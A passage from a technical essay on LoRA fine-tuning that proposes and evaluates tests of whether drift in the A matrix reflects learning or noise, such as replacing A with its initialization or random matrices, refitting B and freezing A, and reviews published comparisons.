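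*CARE-LoRA* includes an analysis that makes this easy to see. The method saves memory by discarding each input x and later reconstructing it from Ax by least squares. Apart from a small stabilising constant, its gradient for A has the form

K A S

where K is an r × r matrix. The signal from the loss enters only through K, which recombines the r rows of AS. The directions themselves come from applying S to A's existing rows, which stretches each row along the strongest activation directions. The paper proves that this moves the row space except in special cases, such as when S is a multiple of the identity, and presents the movement as an advantage over freezing A. But almost any K would produce it, including one computed from meaningless labels.

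Ordinary LoRA uses the exact inputs, so its gradients aren't confined to the rows of AS. The same concern applies, however. Suppose the coefficients that multiply the inputs have random signs and no relation to them. Under SGD, the resulting noise in each row of A has a covariance proportional to S, and

ρ_S/ρ ≈ √(d_in · tr(S²)) / tr(S)

If one direction holds 40% of the energy in a layer with 4,096 inputs and the rest spreads evenly, this ratio is about 26 for noise alone. That is nearly two-thirds of the maximum of 40, which drift entirely along the strongest direction would reach. A noise drift of only ρ = 0.02 therefore gives a ρ_S of about 0.5, which an analyst who used a baseline ratio of 1 would mistake for strong evidence of learning.

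Adam weakens the alignment to a degree that depends on how the strong direction is spread across coordinates. If the direction is a single coordinate with very large activations, Adam divides that coordinate's gradients by their typical size, so A moves no further along it than along any other coordinate, and the alignment almost disappears. If the direction spreads over many coordinates, Adam evens out the sizes of the entries but keeps their signs. For a direction with Gaussian-like entries, the vector of signs has a cosine of 0.80 with the original, so most of the alignment remains.

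For this reason I wouldn't rely on the formula in an Adam run. A control run with scrambled labels, started from the same A_0, gives an empirical baseline for ρ_S/ρ, captured energy and gradient alignment. The control is imperfect because the model may memorise the scrambled labels or learn to predict the most common one.

### Testing whether the drift recurs

Testing whether A drifts the same way in two separate runs would answer the objection more directly. One would train two adapters from the same A_0, with the same settings and number of updates, on two disjoint halves of the data, then flatten their drifts, D_1 and D_2, and take the cosine between them. If each drift consists of a common part and an unrelated part of its own, the cosine estimates the common part's share of the squared drift. No published study appears to have applied this proposed test to LoRA's A.

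The test works because useless drift along a strong activation direction has no preferred sign. Suppose noise pushes both adapters along the same direction u. One row of A may gain weight on u in the first run and lose it in the second. The two drifts would be perfectly aligned under any comparison of subspaces, since both lie along u. But the cosine between the flattened matrices is zero on average, because it also compares the signs and sizes row by row. Both runs must start from the same A_0, because otherwise row 3 of one adapter does not correspond to row 3 of the other.

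A single pair of matrices may not be enough to detect a shared component of the drift. For two unrelated drifts spread evenly over a rank-16 matrix with 4,096 inputs, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of 0.004. If the noise follows the activations and one direction holds 40% of the energy, the standard deviation rises to about 0.1, which would hide a shared component that makes up 5% of the squared drift. Averaging over 100 adapted matrices lowers the standard deviation to about 0.01, assuming the noise in different layers is roughly independent.

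Weight decay shrinks A_0 in both runs, which gives the two drifts a shared component that doesn't come from learning. Subtracting each drift's component along A_0 removes this effect. Comparing D_1(x − μ) with D_2(x − μ) over a sample of inputs also keeps a shared response to the mean input from dominating the cosine.

Training two adapters on the same data in different orders is a weaker version of the test. It shows whether the drift depends on batch order, but both adapters see the same examples, so any drift caused by memorising them may recur. If the drift recurs across orders but not across halves of the data, it probably reflects the particular training set.

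Gröger and colleagues ran a similar test with their shift adapters, training three on disjoint sets of eight examples and averaging the learned vectors. For the style and persona behaviours, the average kept 59% of the gain of an adapter trained on the full data, compared with 47% for a single small-data adapter. Rescaling a single adapter to the average's length gave 50%, so most of the improvement came from a better direction. On a lookup table, where each adapter had seen different entries, the average kept 7% of the gain, compared with 10% for a single adapter. These results are as expected if averaging preserves what the adapters learn in common and weakens what each learns from its own examples. But a shift adapter has no A, so the experiment doesn't test whether A's drift recurs.

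Existing checkpoints might be enough to answer part of the question without new training. Subtracting the shared A_0 from the trained matrices of Ban and Ji's two simulated clients would give a version of the test. However, the clients also had different kinds of task, so a low cosine would be ambiguous.

Recurring drift can still be noise drift in the sense used here. Training may increase A's response to the mean input in every run because that reduces the loss quickly, even if B could have done the same job with A_0. Conversely, an adapter may need drift that never recurs, because its B learned from the features A had drifted into. Training on two halves of the data could even produce different features that work equally well. The recurrence test can distinguish systematic drift from accidental drift, but finding out whether a finished adapter depends on its drift requires removing it.

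## Replacing A in a finished adapter

To remove the drift from a finished adapter, an analyst can load A_0 in place of A_T and run the model again. Loading a fresh random matrix takes no more work, and the analyst can then either keep the trained B or refit it. This gives three replacements that need no retraining:

1. Restore A_0 and keep B_T, to find out whether this B depends on the drift.
2. Insert a fresh random A and keep B_T, to find out whether the two matrices are specific to each other.
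3. Insert a fresh random A and refit B, to find out whether the row space of A_T matters.

For a single layer, the recovered share measures how closely the new adapter reproduces the old one:

recovered share = 1 − (average squared difference between the new and old outputs) / (average squared old output)

It is 100% if the outputs are identical, 0% if the new adapter's outputs are as far from the old adapter's as the outputs with no adapter are, and negative if they are farther.

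### Restoring A_0

Restoring A_0 removes sB_T(A_T − A_0)x from the layer's output, a term Liao and Yu call the learned signal. If the model behaves as before, the drift was noise drift. If its behaviour changes, B_T may depend on something A learned, or it may only have compensated for a harmless change in A. For example, if weight decay shrank A by 18% and B grew to offset this, restoring A_0 makes the adapter's output 22% too large, but scaling B down would fix this completely. Refitting B to A_0 distinguishes the two cases.

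This replacement would be a useful check on interpretations of individual rows of A. The appendix of *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* shows directions, described there as cherry-picked, including one that consistently activates on the token "Wait". Restoring A_0 in that layer would show whether the adapter relies on how training changed that direction.

### A fresh A with the old B

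The second replacement should fail even if A didn't change during training, because B_T was trained on the r numbers the old A produces, and the fresh matrix produces different ones. If the inputs spread evenly over all directions and A was frozen, the new output is as large as the old one but unrelated to it. The squared error is then twice the squared output, so the recovered share is −100%, compared with 0% for deleting the adapter.

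Mixing the rows of A_T will usually ruin the adapter's output unless B_T is changed to match, even though the row space stays the same. If the adapter fails with a freshly drawn A, the failure therefore shows only that B_T fits the A it was trained with.

### Refitting B to a fresh A

Let M = B_T A_T be the finished update, leaving out the constant s, and let Q be the fresh r × d_in matrix. The refit looks for the B′ that minimises the average of ‖Mx − B′Qx‖² over the layer's inputs. This is ordinary least-squares regression, with the r numbers in Qx as predictors and the adapter's old output as the target. Setting the derivative with respect to B′ to zero gives

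B′QSQᵀ = MSQᵀ

B′ = MSQᵀ(QSQᵀ)⁻¹

Zhu and colleagues prove this as a lemma about training B on a target change in the weights, with A fixed. They assume that the inputs have a mean of zero and that Q has orthonormal rows. Using S instead of the covariance removes the first assumption, and the second is unnecessary as long as QSQᵀ is invertible. The same substitution in their expression for the loss gives

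recovered share = tr(MSQᵀ(QSQᵀ)⁻¹QSMᵀ) / tr(MSMᵀ)

Setting Q = A_T gives B′ = B_T and a share of 100%, which is a quick test of the code. Setting Q = A_0 gives the refit that defines functional change.

The refit weights every output coordinate equally, but some outputs affect the loss more than others. Weighting the squared errors by a fixed positive definite matrix would change the recovered share but not B′, so an analyst can compute the weighted and unweighted shares from the same refit.

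### How much a random A can recover

If the inputs spread evenly over all directions, S is a multiple of the identity, and the recovered share for an M unrelated to Q averages r/d_in, the chance level for a random row space. Zhang and colleagues use the same fact in the LoRA-FA paper to argue that a random A preserves a fixed average share of any gradient.

If the inputs spread evenly over only k directions, the average share rises to r/k. With 160 directions, a fresh rank-16 matrix recovers 10% on average. When k is at most r, it recovers everything, as in the first section's example of inputs confined to r directions.

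But the recovered share can fall below r/d_in. When r is small and no direction dominates, a part of M that acts on an input direction with energy λ has a recovered share of about rλ/tr(S). Suppose half the directions carry 100 times as much energy as the other half, and the adapter acts only on the weaker half. The recovered share is then about a fiftieth of r/d_in.

This case conflicts with a theorem of Zhu and colleagues, which states that when the layer is much wider than r, fitting B to a fixed random A works at least as well, with high probability, as fitting A to a fixed random B. But a random B recovers a fraction r/d_out on average whatever the inputs are, so it would do better here if the layer has equally many inputs and outputs. The theorem seems to need an extra assumption that M doesn't favour weak input directions.

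### An adapter that adds a constant vector

An adapter that adds the same vector c to every output is a favourable case for a random A. The case is realistic, since a shared component makes up most of the output of many adapters. Suppose half the activation energy lies in the mean input μ and the rest is spread evenly over many directions.

Each row of Q then gives a number with two parts. One is the row's response to μ, which is the same for every input, and the other varies from input to input. The two have equal energy on average, and the varying parts are nearly independent across rows. B′ therefore has r noisy readings of a constant, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1. Combining them gives a ratio of about r, and the recovered share is about

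r/(r + 1)

The recovered share is 94% at rank 16 and 50% at rank 1. If the mean accounts for a share m of the energy instead of half, the formula becomes mr/(mr + 1 − m). Even with m = 0.1, a rank-16 matrix recovers 64%. By contrast, a random B with a refitted A would recover only r/d_out of the constant vector, or 0.4% at rank 16 with 4,096 outputs.

The formula uses the average size of Q's response to μ, but the actual size varies a lot between draws at low rank. At rank 1, a tenth of fresh draws would recover less than 2% and another tenth more than 73%, with an average of about 34%, not half. At rank 16, four-fifths of draws would recover between 90% and 96%.

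An experiment by Gröger and colleagues helps relate these shares to behaviour. They scaled trained shift vectors up and down on nine behaviours and found that at least 90% of the gain survived between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained length, and half survived between 0.61 and 1.86 times. The refitted rank-16 adapter adds c at 0.94 of its length on average, which is inside the first range, although this factor varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.24. A rank-1 refit with the typical recovery of one half adds c at half its length, which is outside both ranges.

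If the refit could also add a bias vector, it would recover the constant part of the output completely for any Q. The recovered share would then measure only the input-dependent part. Reporting the share with and without a bias distinguishes an adapter that depends on particular input directions from one that only adds a constant.

### Comparing the replacements

The table gives the average recovered share for five constructed adapters. The first three have rank 16 and 4,096 inputs with evenly spread activations. The fourth is the rank-1 example from the first section, in which A learned one strong input direction while ρ was only 9%. The last has rank 16 and half its activation energy in the mean, and its A is unchanged from its initialization.

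| Adapter | A_0, B_T kept | Fresh A, B_T kept | A_0, B refitted | Fresh A, B refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen in training | 100% | −100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| A shrunk by 18% | 95% | −149% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Spread drift, ρ = 0.7 | 67% | −67% | 67% | 0.4% |
| One learned direction, ρ = 0.09 | 42% | −21% | 47% | 6% |
| Constant vector, A frozen | 100% | −12% | 100% | 89% |

(The last figure is 89% and not 94% because an adapter built on a random A already leaks some input-dependent noise, which a different random A can't reproduce.)

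Only the refit to A_0 identifies the adapters whose A changed in a way that B can't undo. A low share for a fresh A is weak evidence of learning, since the frozen adapter in the first row also has a low share. A high share is more informative, because it means that almost any row space would work.

The third row shows why output energy isn't enough to judge whether drift in A is useful. A random walk produced the drift in this row, yet a third of the adapter's output energy depends on it. That third could help the model, because B learned to use whatever A had become, or it could be noise that training never removed. Only the loss can distinguish these possibilities.

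### Published replacements

No published study appears to have replaced A alone in a finished LoRA adapter, with or without refitting B. In the closest precedent, *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) replaced whole layers of trained image classifiers. They either restored a layer's initial weights or drew new ones, left the other layers unchanged, and measured the test error without retraining.

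In a small network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, drawing new random weights for any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring a layer's initial weights did serious harm only in the first layer. One would expect this difference in the later layers if the rest of the network had adapted to their particular initial random features. How far a layer's weights had moved in training didn't clearly predict whether the layer could be reset to its initial weights without serious harm. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applied the test to trained agents, notes that in the earlier results, later layers of image classifiers often changed a lot and could still be reset.

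In residual networks, by contrast, the blocks that tolerated a reset to their initial weights generally tolerated new random weights too. Each block adds its output to its unchanged input, and Zhang, Bengio and Singer suggest that the unchanged input dominates in these blocks. A LoRA adapter's output is also added to a larger signal, W_0x, so a model may still work after A is replaced with a new random matrix simply because the adapter contributes little at that layer.

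Evidence from LoRA itself is indirect. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) trained pairs of adapters on the same task from different seeds and interpolated between their parameters. Accuracy dropped to 39% with ordinary LoRA, compared with 79% for adapters trained with the paper's progressive strategy. Halfway between two adapters, the product of the averaged matrices is

¼(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)

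The last two terms pair each B with the other adapter's A, which is close to the second replacement. Ban and Ji found little similarity between A matrices from different seeds, so these terms are probably mostly noise. But the first two terms add up to only about half of a normal update, which could also lower accuracy.

*CoRe-MoE* (2026) kept the input and output directions of earlier adapters fixed and trained only a small matrix connecting them for each new task. On two tasks, this performed nearly as well as full LoRA, while a connecting matrix from a different task did worse. This suggests that directions can be reused if the connecting matrix is fitted to the task. But the directions were learned, not random, and the matrix was retrained.

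*Compress then Serve* is perhaps closer to a refit, but it fits its shared structure to the adapters instead of drawing it at random. The federated method of Malekmohammadi and colleagues adds the trained product BA to the model's weights before each new draw of A, so an old B is never paired with a new A.

### What to measure

The recovered share describes one layer. To measure the effect on the whole model, an analyst should run the base model, the original adapter and each replacement on the same held-out examples and report three results.

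If the replacement made the model worse at the task, the loss on held-out task data rises. The loss can also fall, if A's drift during training was harmful noise.

The **KL divergence from the original adapter** detects changes in behaviour that leave the loss the same. At each position in a fixed text, let p be the next-token probabilities with the original adapter and q those after A is replaced. The divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens in the vocabulary, averaged over positions. Its size can be judged against the divergence between the original adapter and the base model. A value of 0.01 is small if removing the adapter gives 0.5, but large if removing it gives 0.02.

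Task score is most useful when expressed as the share of the fine-tuning gain that remains after replacing A, because the base model may already do fairly well. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, the base model's raw score was five-sixths of LoRA's. Sampling noise also matters. With 1,000 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, more than a tenth of LoRA's average gain in those experiments.

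Any test that replaces A with a fresh random matrix should use several draws and report the spread of the results as well as their average. Calculating the recovered share for twenty draws is fast, because each draw needs only one regression per layer. The benchmarks are slower, so they can be run on a few of those draws.

### Mistakes that change the result

A mismatch in scale can be mistaken for a mismatch in direction. If drift has lengthened A by 22%, a fresh matrix Q drawn at the initial scale gives smaller responses even where its directions are suitable. Matching the Frobenius norms may not correct this, because a small drift along a strong activation direction can increase Ax many times. An analyst who keeps B_T should also test a version of Q scaled so that the average of ‖Qx‖² equals that of ‖A_Tx‖². If B is refitted, the scale of Q no longer matters, since doubling Q halves B′.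 The multiplier α/r still matters, because if the recorded outputs include it and the software applies it again, the new adapter will be twice as strong as intended when α is twice the rank.

Replacing A in every layer at once can make each layer look more important than it is. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that layers that could be reset individually generally couldn't all be reset together, although about half the layers could be with a well-chosen group. But replacing A in one layer at a time can hide a change spread over many layers, because each contributes so little. The best approach is to do both, and also to replace A in groups of neighbouring layers.

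*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests adapters that let a model answer questions about activations. It sets B to zero in one range of layers, measures the effect, and restores the original matrices before testing the next range. The same procedure can also be used to test replacing A. Comparing the effect of replacing A with the effect of setting B to zero shows how much of each range's contribution survives the replacement.

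When several layers are replaced, a new adapter in an early layer changes the inputs to later ones, so an analyst can refit the layers in order. For each layer, the analyst records the inputs from the partly replaced model and keeps the original adapter's outputs as the target.

Using too few inputs makes a random A look better than it is. With N independent inputs, a regression on r unrelated predictors appears to recover about r/N of the output. At rank 16 with 100 inputs, that is 16%, when the true figure might be 0.4%. On new inputs, the same refit would recover about −19%. At rank 256, even 1,000 inputs give an apparent recovery of 26%. Tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so 1,000 tokens provide less information than 1,000 independent inputs. The refit should use thousands of tokens from many prompts, and the recovered share should be measured on prompts that the refit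 didn't use.

Substituting an early checkpoint for A_0 is riskier here than when measuring distance. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that in some of the ResNet50 networks they tested, resetting many layers to their state after the first epoch did more harm than resetting them to their initial weights.

All adapters should stay unmerged from the base weights during the comparison. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 adapters before and after merging them into bfloat16 weights. On 3,406 test prompts, the two versions gave the same answer 92.4% to 99.1% of the time. If an analyst compares a merged original with an unmerged replacement, rounding alone could change several percent of the answers.

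## Retraining with frozen or resampled random A matrices

Refitting B shows whether a random row space can reproduce one particular adapter. To test whether the task needs a learned A at all, researchers draw a random A before training, freeze it, train B on the task, and compare the result with ordinary LoRA on held-out data.

Researchers can match the frozen-A and learned-A adapters by rank or by number of trained parameters. At equal rank, the comparison isolates the effect of learning A, but the frozen-A adapter has about half as many trained parameters. Doubling its rank makes the counts equal if the layer has as many inputs as outputs, but also gives B twice as many random features. If a frozen rank-16 A then beats a learned rank-8 A, the extra features may have helped more than learning A did.

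Equal scores mean that learning A was unnecessary for reaching that score, but a given A_T may still have learned something. Suppose a task depends on one input direction u. Ordinary LoRA might turn a row of A towards u, while a frozen-A adapter might combine weak signals of u from sixteen random rows and amplify them through B. Both could classify 90% of examples correctly, but removing the drift from the first adapter would still break it.

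### Why freezing A costs less than freezing B

Zhu and colleagues analysed a single linear layer whose weights should change by Δ. If B is fixed as a random matrix U with r orthonormal columns, the best A is UᵀΔ, whatever the inputs are. The adapter then outputs UUᵀΔx, the part of the desired change Δx that lies in U's r output directions. On average, this part contains a fraction r/d_out of the desired change's energy, and training A cannot recover the rest.

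Freezing A restricts the inputs instead. B can still produce any output, but it has to predict that output from r random features of x. The loss is small if those features contain most of the information about x that the layer needs.

The same difference appears in classification. Training a single layer with A frozen amounts to logistic regression on r random features, and every class score can change freely. Freezing B instead restricts changes in the class scores to a random r-dimensional subspace.

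The theorem compares freezing A with freezing B, so it doesn't show that freezing A is as good as training both. For that comparison, Zhu and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error. The bound grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so freezing either A or B in a square layer reduces it by a factor of √2. The bound doesn't cover training error, so test error could still be high even if the gap is small.

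### The first comparisons

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on GLUE at rank 8. With the default initialization, frozen-A training and ordinary LoRA both averaged 87.2 over seven tasks. With A initialized to random orthonormal rows, frozen-A training averaged 87.4 and ordinary LoRA averaged 87.7. Doubling the frozen adapter's rank changed its average to 87.1 with the default initialization and 87.5 with the orthonormal one, so the extra random features hardly helped.

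Frozen-A training scored about 3 points higher than ordinary LoRA on grammatical acceptability and 2 to 3 points lower on one entailment task. Without the grammar task, ordinary LoRA's average is 0.4 points higher with the default initialization and nearly 1 point higher with the orthonormal one. Repeated runs on the grammar task differed by a point or two, so the near-equality on GLUE depends partly on one noisy task.

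Freezing an orthonormal B and training A gave an average of 85.1. When B was drawn by the default uniform rule, the average fell to 64.4, but ordinary LoRA with the same initialization also fell, to 69.3. The scale of B is probably the cause. The rule sets the range of the entries from the number of columns, and B has only eight, so its entries start out very large.

On summarisation, learning A worked better than freezing it. Zhu and colleagues trained BART-large on two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, using rank 16 for the frozen-A adapter and rank 8 for ordinary LoRA to match the number of trained parameters. Ordinary LoRA had the higher ROUGE-1 score on both datasets, with 43.8 compared with 42.9 on XSum and 44.0 compared with 43.7 on CNN/DailyMail.

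The MMLU experiment used Llama-2-7B trained on general instructions. A frozen A at rank 64 beat ordinary LoRA at rank 32 in all four subject groups, averaging 46.5 overall against 44.8. The equal-rank result is unusable as printed because the frozen-A adapter has a lower score in every group but a higher average.

The image experiments used DomainBed, a collection of datasets that test whether a classifier trained on one kind of picture works on others. With the same number of trained parameters, the frozen-A adapter scored 75.4% on unfamiliar kinds of picture in the VLCS dataset, against 56.4% for ordinary LoRA. But ordinary LoRA also did worse on VLCS than training only the final classification layer, even on the kind of picture it had trained on. The LoRA run had probably gone wrong, so the gap isn't good evidence for random projections. On the PACS dataset, ordinary LoRA was slightly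 better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture.

The clearest evidence for learning A comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. On the camera location used for training, ordinary LoRA reached 87.3% at rank 8, while LoRA with A frozen reached 79.9% at rank 8 and 80.5% at rank 16. Full fine-tuning reached 95.1%. The random features evidently lacked something the task needed, and doubling the rank recovered very little of it.

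LoRA-FA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, freezes A mainly to save memory. The gradient of A depends on the layer's input x, so ordinary LoRA has to store x until the backward pass. With A frozen, storing Ax is enough. At rank 16, this means storing 16 numbers per token instead of the 4,096 in x.

The current version of the method also multiplies B's gradient by (AAᵀ)⁻¹/s² to bring the resulting weight change as close as possible to the full gradient. On six GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base, the method averaged 87.5, against 81.9 for LoRA. This is weak evidence for freezing A, because a second LoRA baseline in the same table, LoRA-QV, scored 86.1. The gradient correction may not explain the lead either. For a wide random A, AAᵀ is nearly a multiple of the identity, so the correction mostly rescales the gradient, and Adam cancels a constant rescaling.

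### Frozen and trained projections in four language models

Yin and colleagues ran the equal-rank comparison on newer models. They trained rank-32 adapters for three epochs on 170,000 commonsense questions and averaged accuracy over eight test sets. They also tried initializing A with the principal directions of the layer's activations, which they estimated from a tenth of the training data.

| Model | Random A, frozen | Random A, trained | Principal directions, frozen | Principal directions, trained |
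|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 73.8 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 81.3 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 83.6 |

Training the random A helped every time, by between 0.5 and 3.8 points. The largest gain may be partly due to unstable training. On Llama-2, DoRA with a frozen A averaged 50.7 and got 12.8% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four choices would give 25%. A lack of useful features shouldn't push a model so far below chance, so the model may have failed to answer in the required format.

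The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the frozen adapters, because Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate whether or not A was trained. Malekmohammadi and colleagues found that the best learning rate rises with rank when A is frozen and resampled but falls slowly with rank when A is trained, so a rate that suits one kind of adapter can be wrong for the other.

Freezing A reduced accuracy much more on some image tasks. Yin and colleagues adapted a vision model to 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, using rank 8. For DoRA, freezing A reduced average accuracy from 85.7% to 84.7% on natural photographs, but from 55.0% to 44.4% on "structured" tasks, such as counting objects or judging distances. A plausible reason is that pretraining makes the categories of natural photographs prominent in the activations, so almost any projection captures them, while the information needed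 for counting lies in weaker directions.

### Drawing a new A during training

If A works only as a random projection, replacing it during training should do no harm, provided the program first adds the current BA to the model's weights. Malekmohammadi and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3.2-3B at rank 64, with 1,000 AdamW steps on commonsense questions. Average accuracy over ten runs was 72.9% with a new A every 20 steps or every 5 steps, and 73.4% with a new A every step. The unadapted model scored 43.3%.

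So a model can learn this task well without keeping any A for more than one step. But the experiment didn't include a learned A or a random A fixed for the whole run, so it can't show how either would have scored. Resampling also removes LoRA's limit on rank. Most of this model's adapted layers have 3,072 inputs, so 48 draws of 64 rows are enough to span the input space, and even the slowest schedule used 50.

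Their formula for the signal-to-noise ratio suggests why new draws of A might help. When A is random, training B changes the weights along GAᵀA instead of the true gradient G. Apart from a constant factor, GAᵀA equals G plus noise with (d_in + 1)/r times the energy of G, or 48 times for this model. A fixed A repeats the same distortion at every step. New draws distort the gradient independently, so if the gradient keeps its direction, the noise averages down to about the level of the signal after 50 draws.

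The matrix AᵀA also determines how training on one input affects another. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) derive a training kernel for LoRA in which A appears only through AᵀA. Freezing A therefore keeps that part of the kernel constant, which may make training steadier.

A fixed random A did badly in one of Malekmohammadi and colleagues' federated experiments, in which most clients had low ranks. The method that froze A for the entire run averaged 65.2% on commonsense questions, while six of the seven methods that trained A scored between 74.9% and 76.3%. Drawing a new random A in every round, with one learning rate for all clients, raised accuracy over the fixed A by 7 points on BoolQ and 14 on OpenBookQA. The fixed A provided too few random directions, and drawing new ones closed most of the gap. Its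 low score therefore doesn't show that A had to be trained.

Freezing A hurt performance much less on GLUE, where ranks were spread evenly from 4 to 128. The average score with A frozen was 78.8, higher than for four of the seven methods that trained A, and resampling A raised the average to 80.3.

### Starting A in better directions

Some directions may work better than random ones, even if random ones are good enough. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a frozen A in the principal activation directions beat a frozen random A on all four models, by 0.6 to 6.2 points. On three of the models, it also beat a randomly initialized A that was trained. Training A helped less when A started in the principal directions, as one would expect if A normally learns, in part, which directions have strong activations.

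Some of these gains are fragile. On Qwen-2.5, two-thirds of the 1.9-point gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The frozen random A scored 62.8% there, about what a model would get by always answering yes, so that run may have failed to learn the task for a reason unrelated to the choice of A. On Llama-3, Yin and colleagues estimated the principal directions with a second algorithm and got 85.0%, the same score as the random A.

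Step size is another possible explanation. With A frozen and B trained by Adam, multiplying A by ten has the same effect as multiplying B's learning rate by ten, apart from weight decay and Adam's ε. Aligning A's rows with the principal directions of the layer's inputs makes Ax much larger. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and its 32 leading directions hold 40% of the activation energy. An A with unit-length rows along those directions gives outputs about twelve times as large as a default random A, so the adapter learns about twelve times as fast at the same nominal learning rate.

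PiSSA starts both LoRA matrices from the leading singular vectors of W_0. In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute PiSSA's advantage to larger weight updates, not to knowledge contained in the singular vectors. To test this, they replaced those vectors with sine waves of different frequencies, scaled to give updates about the same size as PiSSA's. They report that this method, LoRAM, matches or outperforms methods that start from singular vectors.

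Sine waves have no connection to the model's weights or to the task, so this is good evidence that PiSSA's directions are replaceable. It doesn't establish the same for activation or gradient directions, which contain information about the task's data. LoRAM also keeps both matrices trainable, so training can still correct a poor initialization.

Subedi and colleagues looked for conditions in which direction matters and found the strongest evidence when labelled examples were scarce. Their method, PivotLoRA, starts A in the principal activation directions and, after three epochs, replaces its rows with orthonormal ones that span the same space. On BERT-base, it beat ordinary LoRA by an average of 6.9 points with 64 or fewer examples and 3.2 points with 128 or 256. With the full training sets, the average gain was 0.4 points, and PivotLoRA beat LoRA on only three of six tasks.

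In the smallest of these runs, ordinary LoRA could do almost nothing to improve the directions in A. With 64 examples, a batch size of 16 and 15 epochs, training takes 60 updates. At the stated learning rate and the unusually large initial scale of A in their classification code, ρ would be about 1% if the updates followed a random walk, and only about 6% if every step went in the same direction. The baseline was therefore close to frozen-A training, even though A was trainable.

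A larger A can't explain PivotLoRA's advantage, since its A started about 70 times smaller than the baseline's. The control that Subedi and colleagues use to separate the effect of direction from that of learning rate is less convincing. They gave a random A the same learning rates as the principal-direction A, including an average rate for B 16 times A's. With 64 examples, the random A scored 0.444 on the news-topic task AG News, and the principal directions scored 0.751. But the random A was drawn at ordinary LoRA's much larger scale, so the rate for B may have been too high for it. LoRA+, which used the same 16-to-1 ratio, got worse as the number of examples grew from 32 to 256, while ordinary LoRA improved steadily.

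Their learning-rate sweep is a better test. With each method at its best rate, ordinary LoRA averaged 0.622 over three tasks with 64 examples, LoRA+ 0.636, the principal-direction start 0.655 and the full PivotLoRA method 0.667. Without the sweep, the principal-direction start averaged 0.596 on these tasks, less than well-tuned ordinary LoRA. Tuning therefore matters about as much as direction here, but better directions still seem to give an advantage of two or three points.

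Data-based initialization doesn't always help. In the same BERT experiments with 64 examples, EVA averaged 0.429 and LoRA-GA, which takes its directions from the full gradient at the start of training, averaged 0.427, both below ordinary LoRA's 0.488. LoRA-GA did well in the LoRA-FA experiments, scoring 86.7 on GLUE, but that comparison also used the weak LoRA baseline of 81.9. Subedi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yu-Ang Lee and colleagues, who found that ordinary LoRA matches many of its variants once each method's learning rate is tuned.

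### Freezing a trained A

None of these comparisons tests what a particular trained A has learned. A sharper experiment would freeze A_T itself and ask whether it is a better starting point for a new B than a random matrix:

1. Train an ordinary adapter on half of the training data. Keep A_0 and A_T, and discard B_T.
2. Freeze A_T, set a new B to zero, and train it on the other half.
3. Do the same with A_0 and with several fresh random matrices.
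4. Compare all the adapters on held-out data.

Without the data split, A_T would have an unfair advantage because it has already adapted to the examples that the new B trains on. Unlike the refit in a finished adapter, this test doesn't require the new B to reproduce the old outputs, so an A that learned nothing should do no better than a fresh random draw.

The matrices also need the same scale, for the reason that makes IPA's gains hard to interpret. As in a finished adapter, matching the Frobenius norms may not be enough. A more thorough method is to replace each matrix A with

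(ASAᵀ)^(−½) A

This matrix has the same row space as A, but each of its r outputs has an average square of 1, and the average product of any two different outputs is zero. The adapters then differ only in their row spaces. The analyst should still tune B's learning rate separately for each kind of A. Because equalising the outputs amplifies directions to which A_T barely responds, the analyst should also run a version that matches only the average of ‖Ax‖².

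If A_T outperforms both A_0 and the fresh draws, it has gained structure that a new B can use. This structure may only reflect the layer's strong activation directions, which noisy gradients also push A towards. To test this, the comparison can include one matrix trained from the same A_0 on scrambled labels and another built from the principal activation directions. If A_T outperforms the random draws but not these two matrices, it has probably learned about the layer's inputs but little about the task.

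A tie is harder to interpret, because the rank may be high enough for any A to work, or the new B may solve the task in a different way from the old one. Low ranks and small training sets make the test more sensitive. For example, Yin and colleagues found that on Llama-3, adapters starting in the principal directions did as well at rank 8 as ordinary LoRA did at rank 16, while ordinary LoRA's accuracy dropped sharply at rank 8.

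A_T could even do worse than a random matrix. In Subedi and colleagues' experiments on reasoning problems, A started small, grew about sixfold in the first three epochs, and ended with an effective rank of two or less out of eight. A new B trained on such a matrix would receive only about two strong features, unless the analyst equalised the matrix's outputs first.

The closest published comparisons use frozen matrices that are neither random nor trained on the task. Yin and colleagues, for example, froze principal directions, and Zhu and colleagues froze an A apparently taken from the singular vectors of the pretrained weights. Zhu and colleagues' matrix averaged 87.0 on GLUE at rank 8, compared with 87.4 for random orthonormal rows, and both averaged 87.5 at rank 16.

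Detecting differences this small requires many runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs of each kind give a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference between their averages. It would take about 32 runs of each kind to detect a difference of half a point.

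## Trying the tests on adapters whose answer is known

Before relying on any of these tests, an analyst can run them on control adapters, some trained so that A learns nothing and others so that A has to learn. A test that can't distinguish the two kinds is unlikely to do better on an ordinary adapter.

### Controls in which A learns nothing

If A is frozen during training, A_T equals A_0, so ρ and all the principal angles are zero, and restoring A_0 recovers 100% of the output. Any other result points to a mistake, such as using the wrong A_0.

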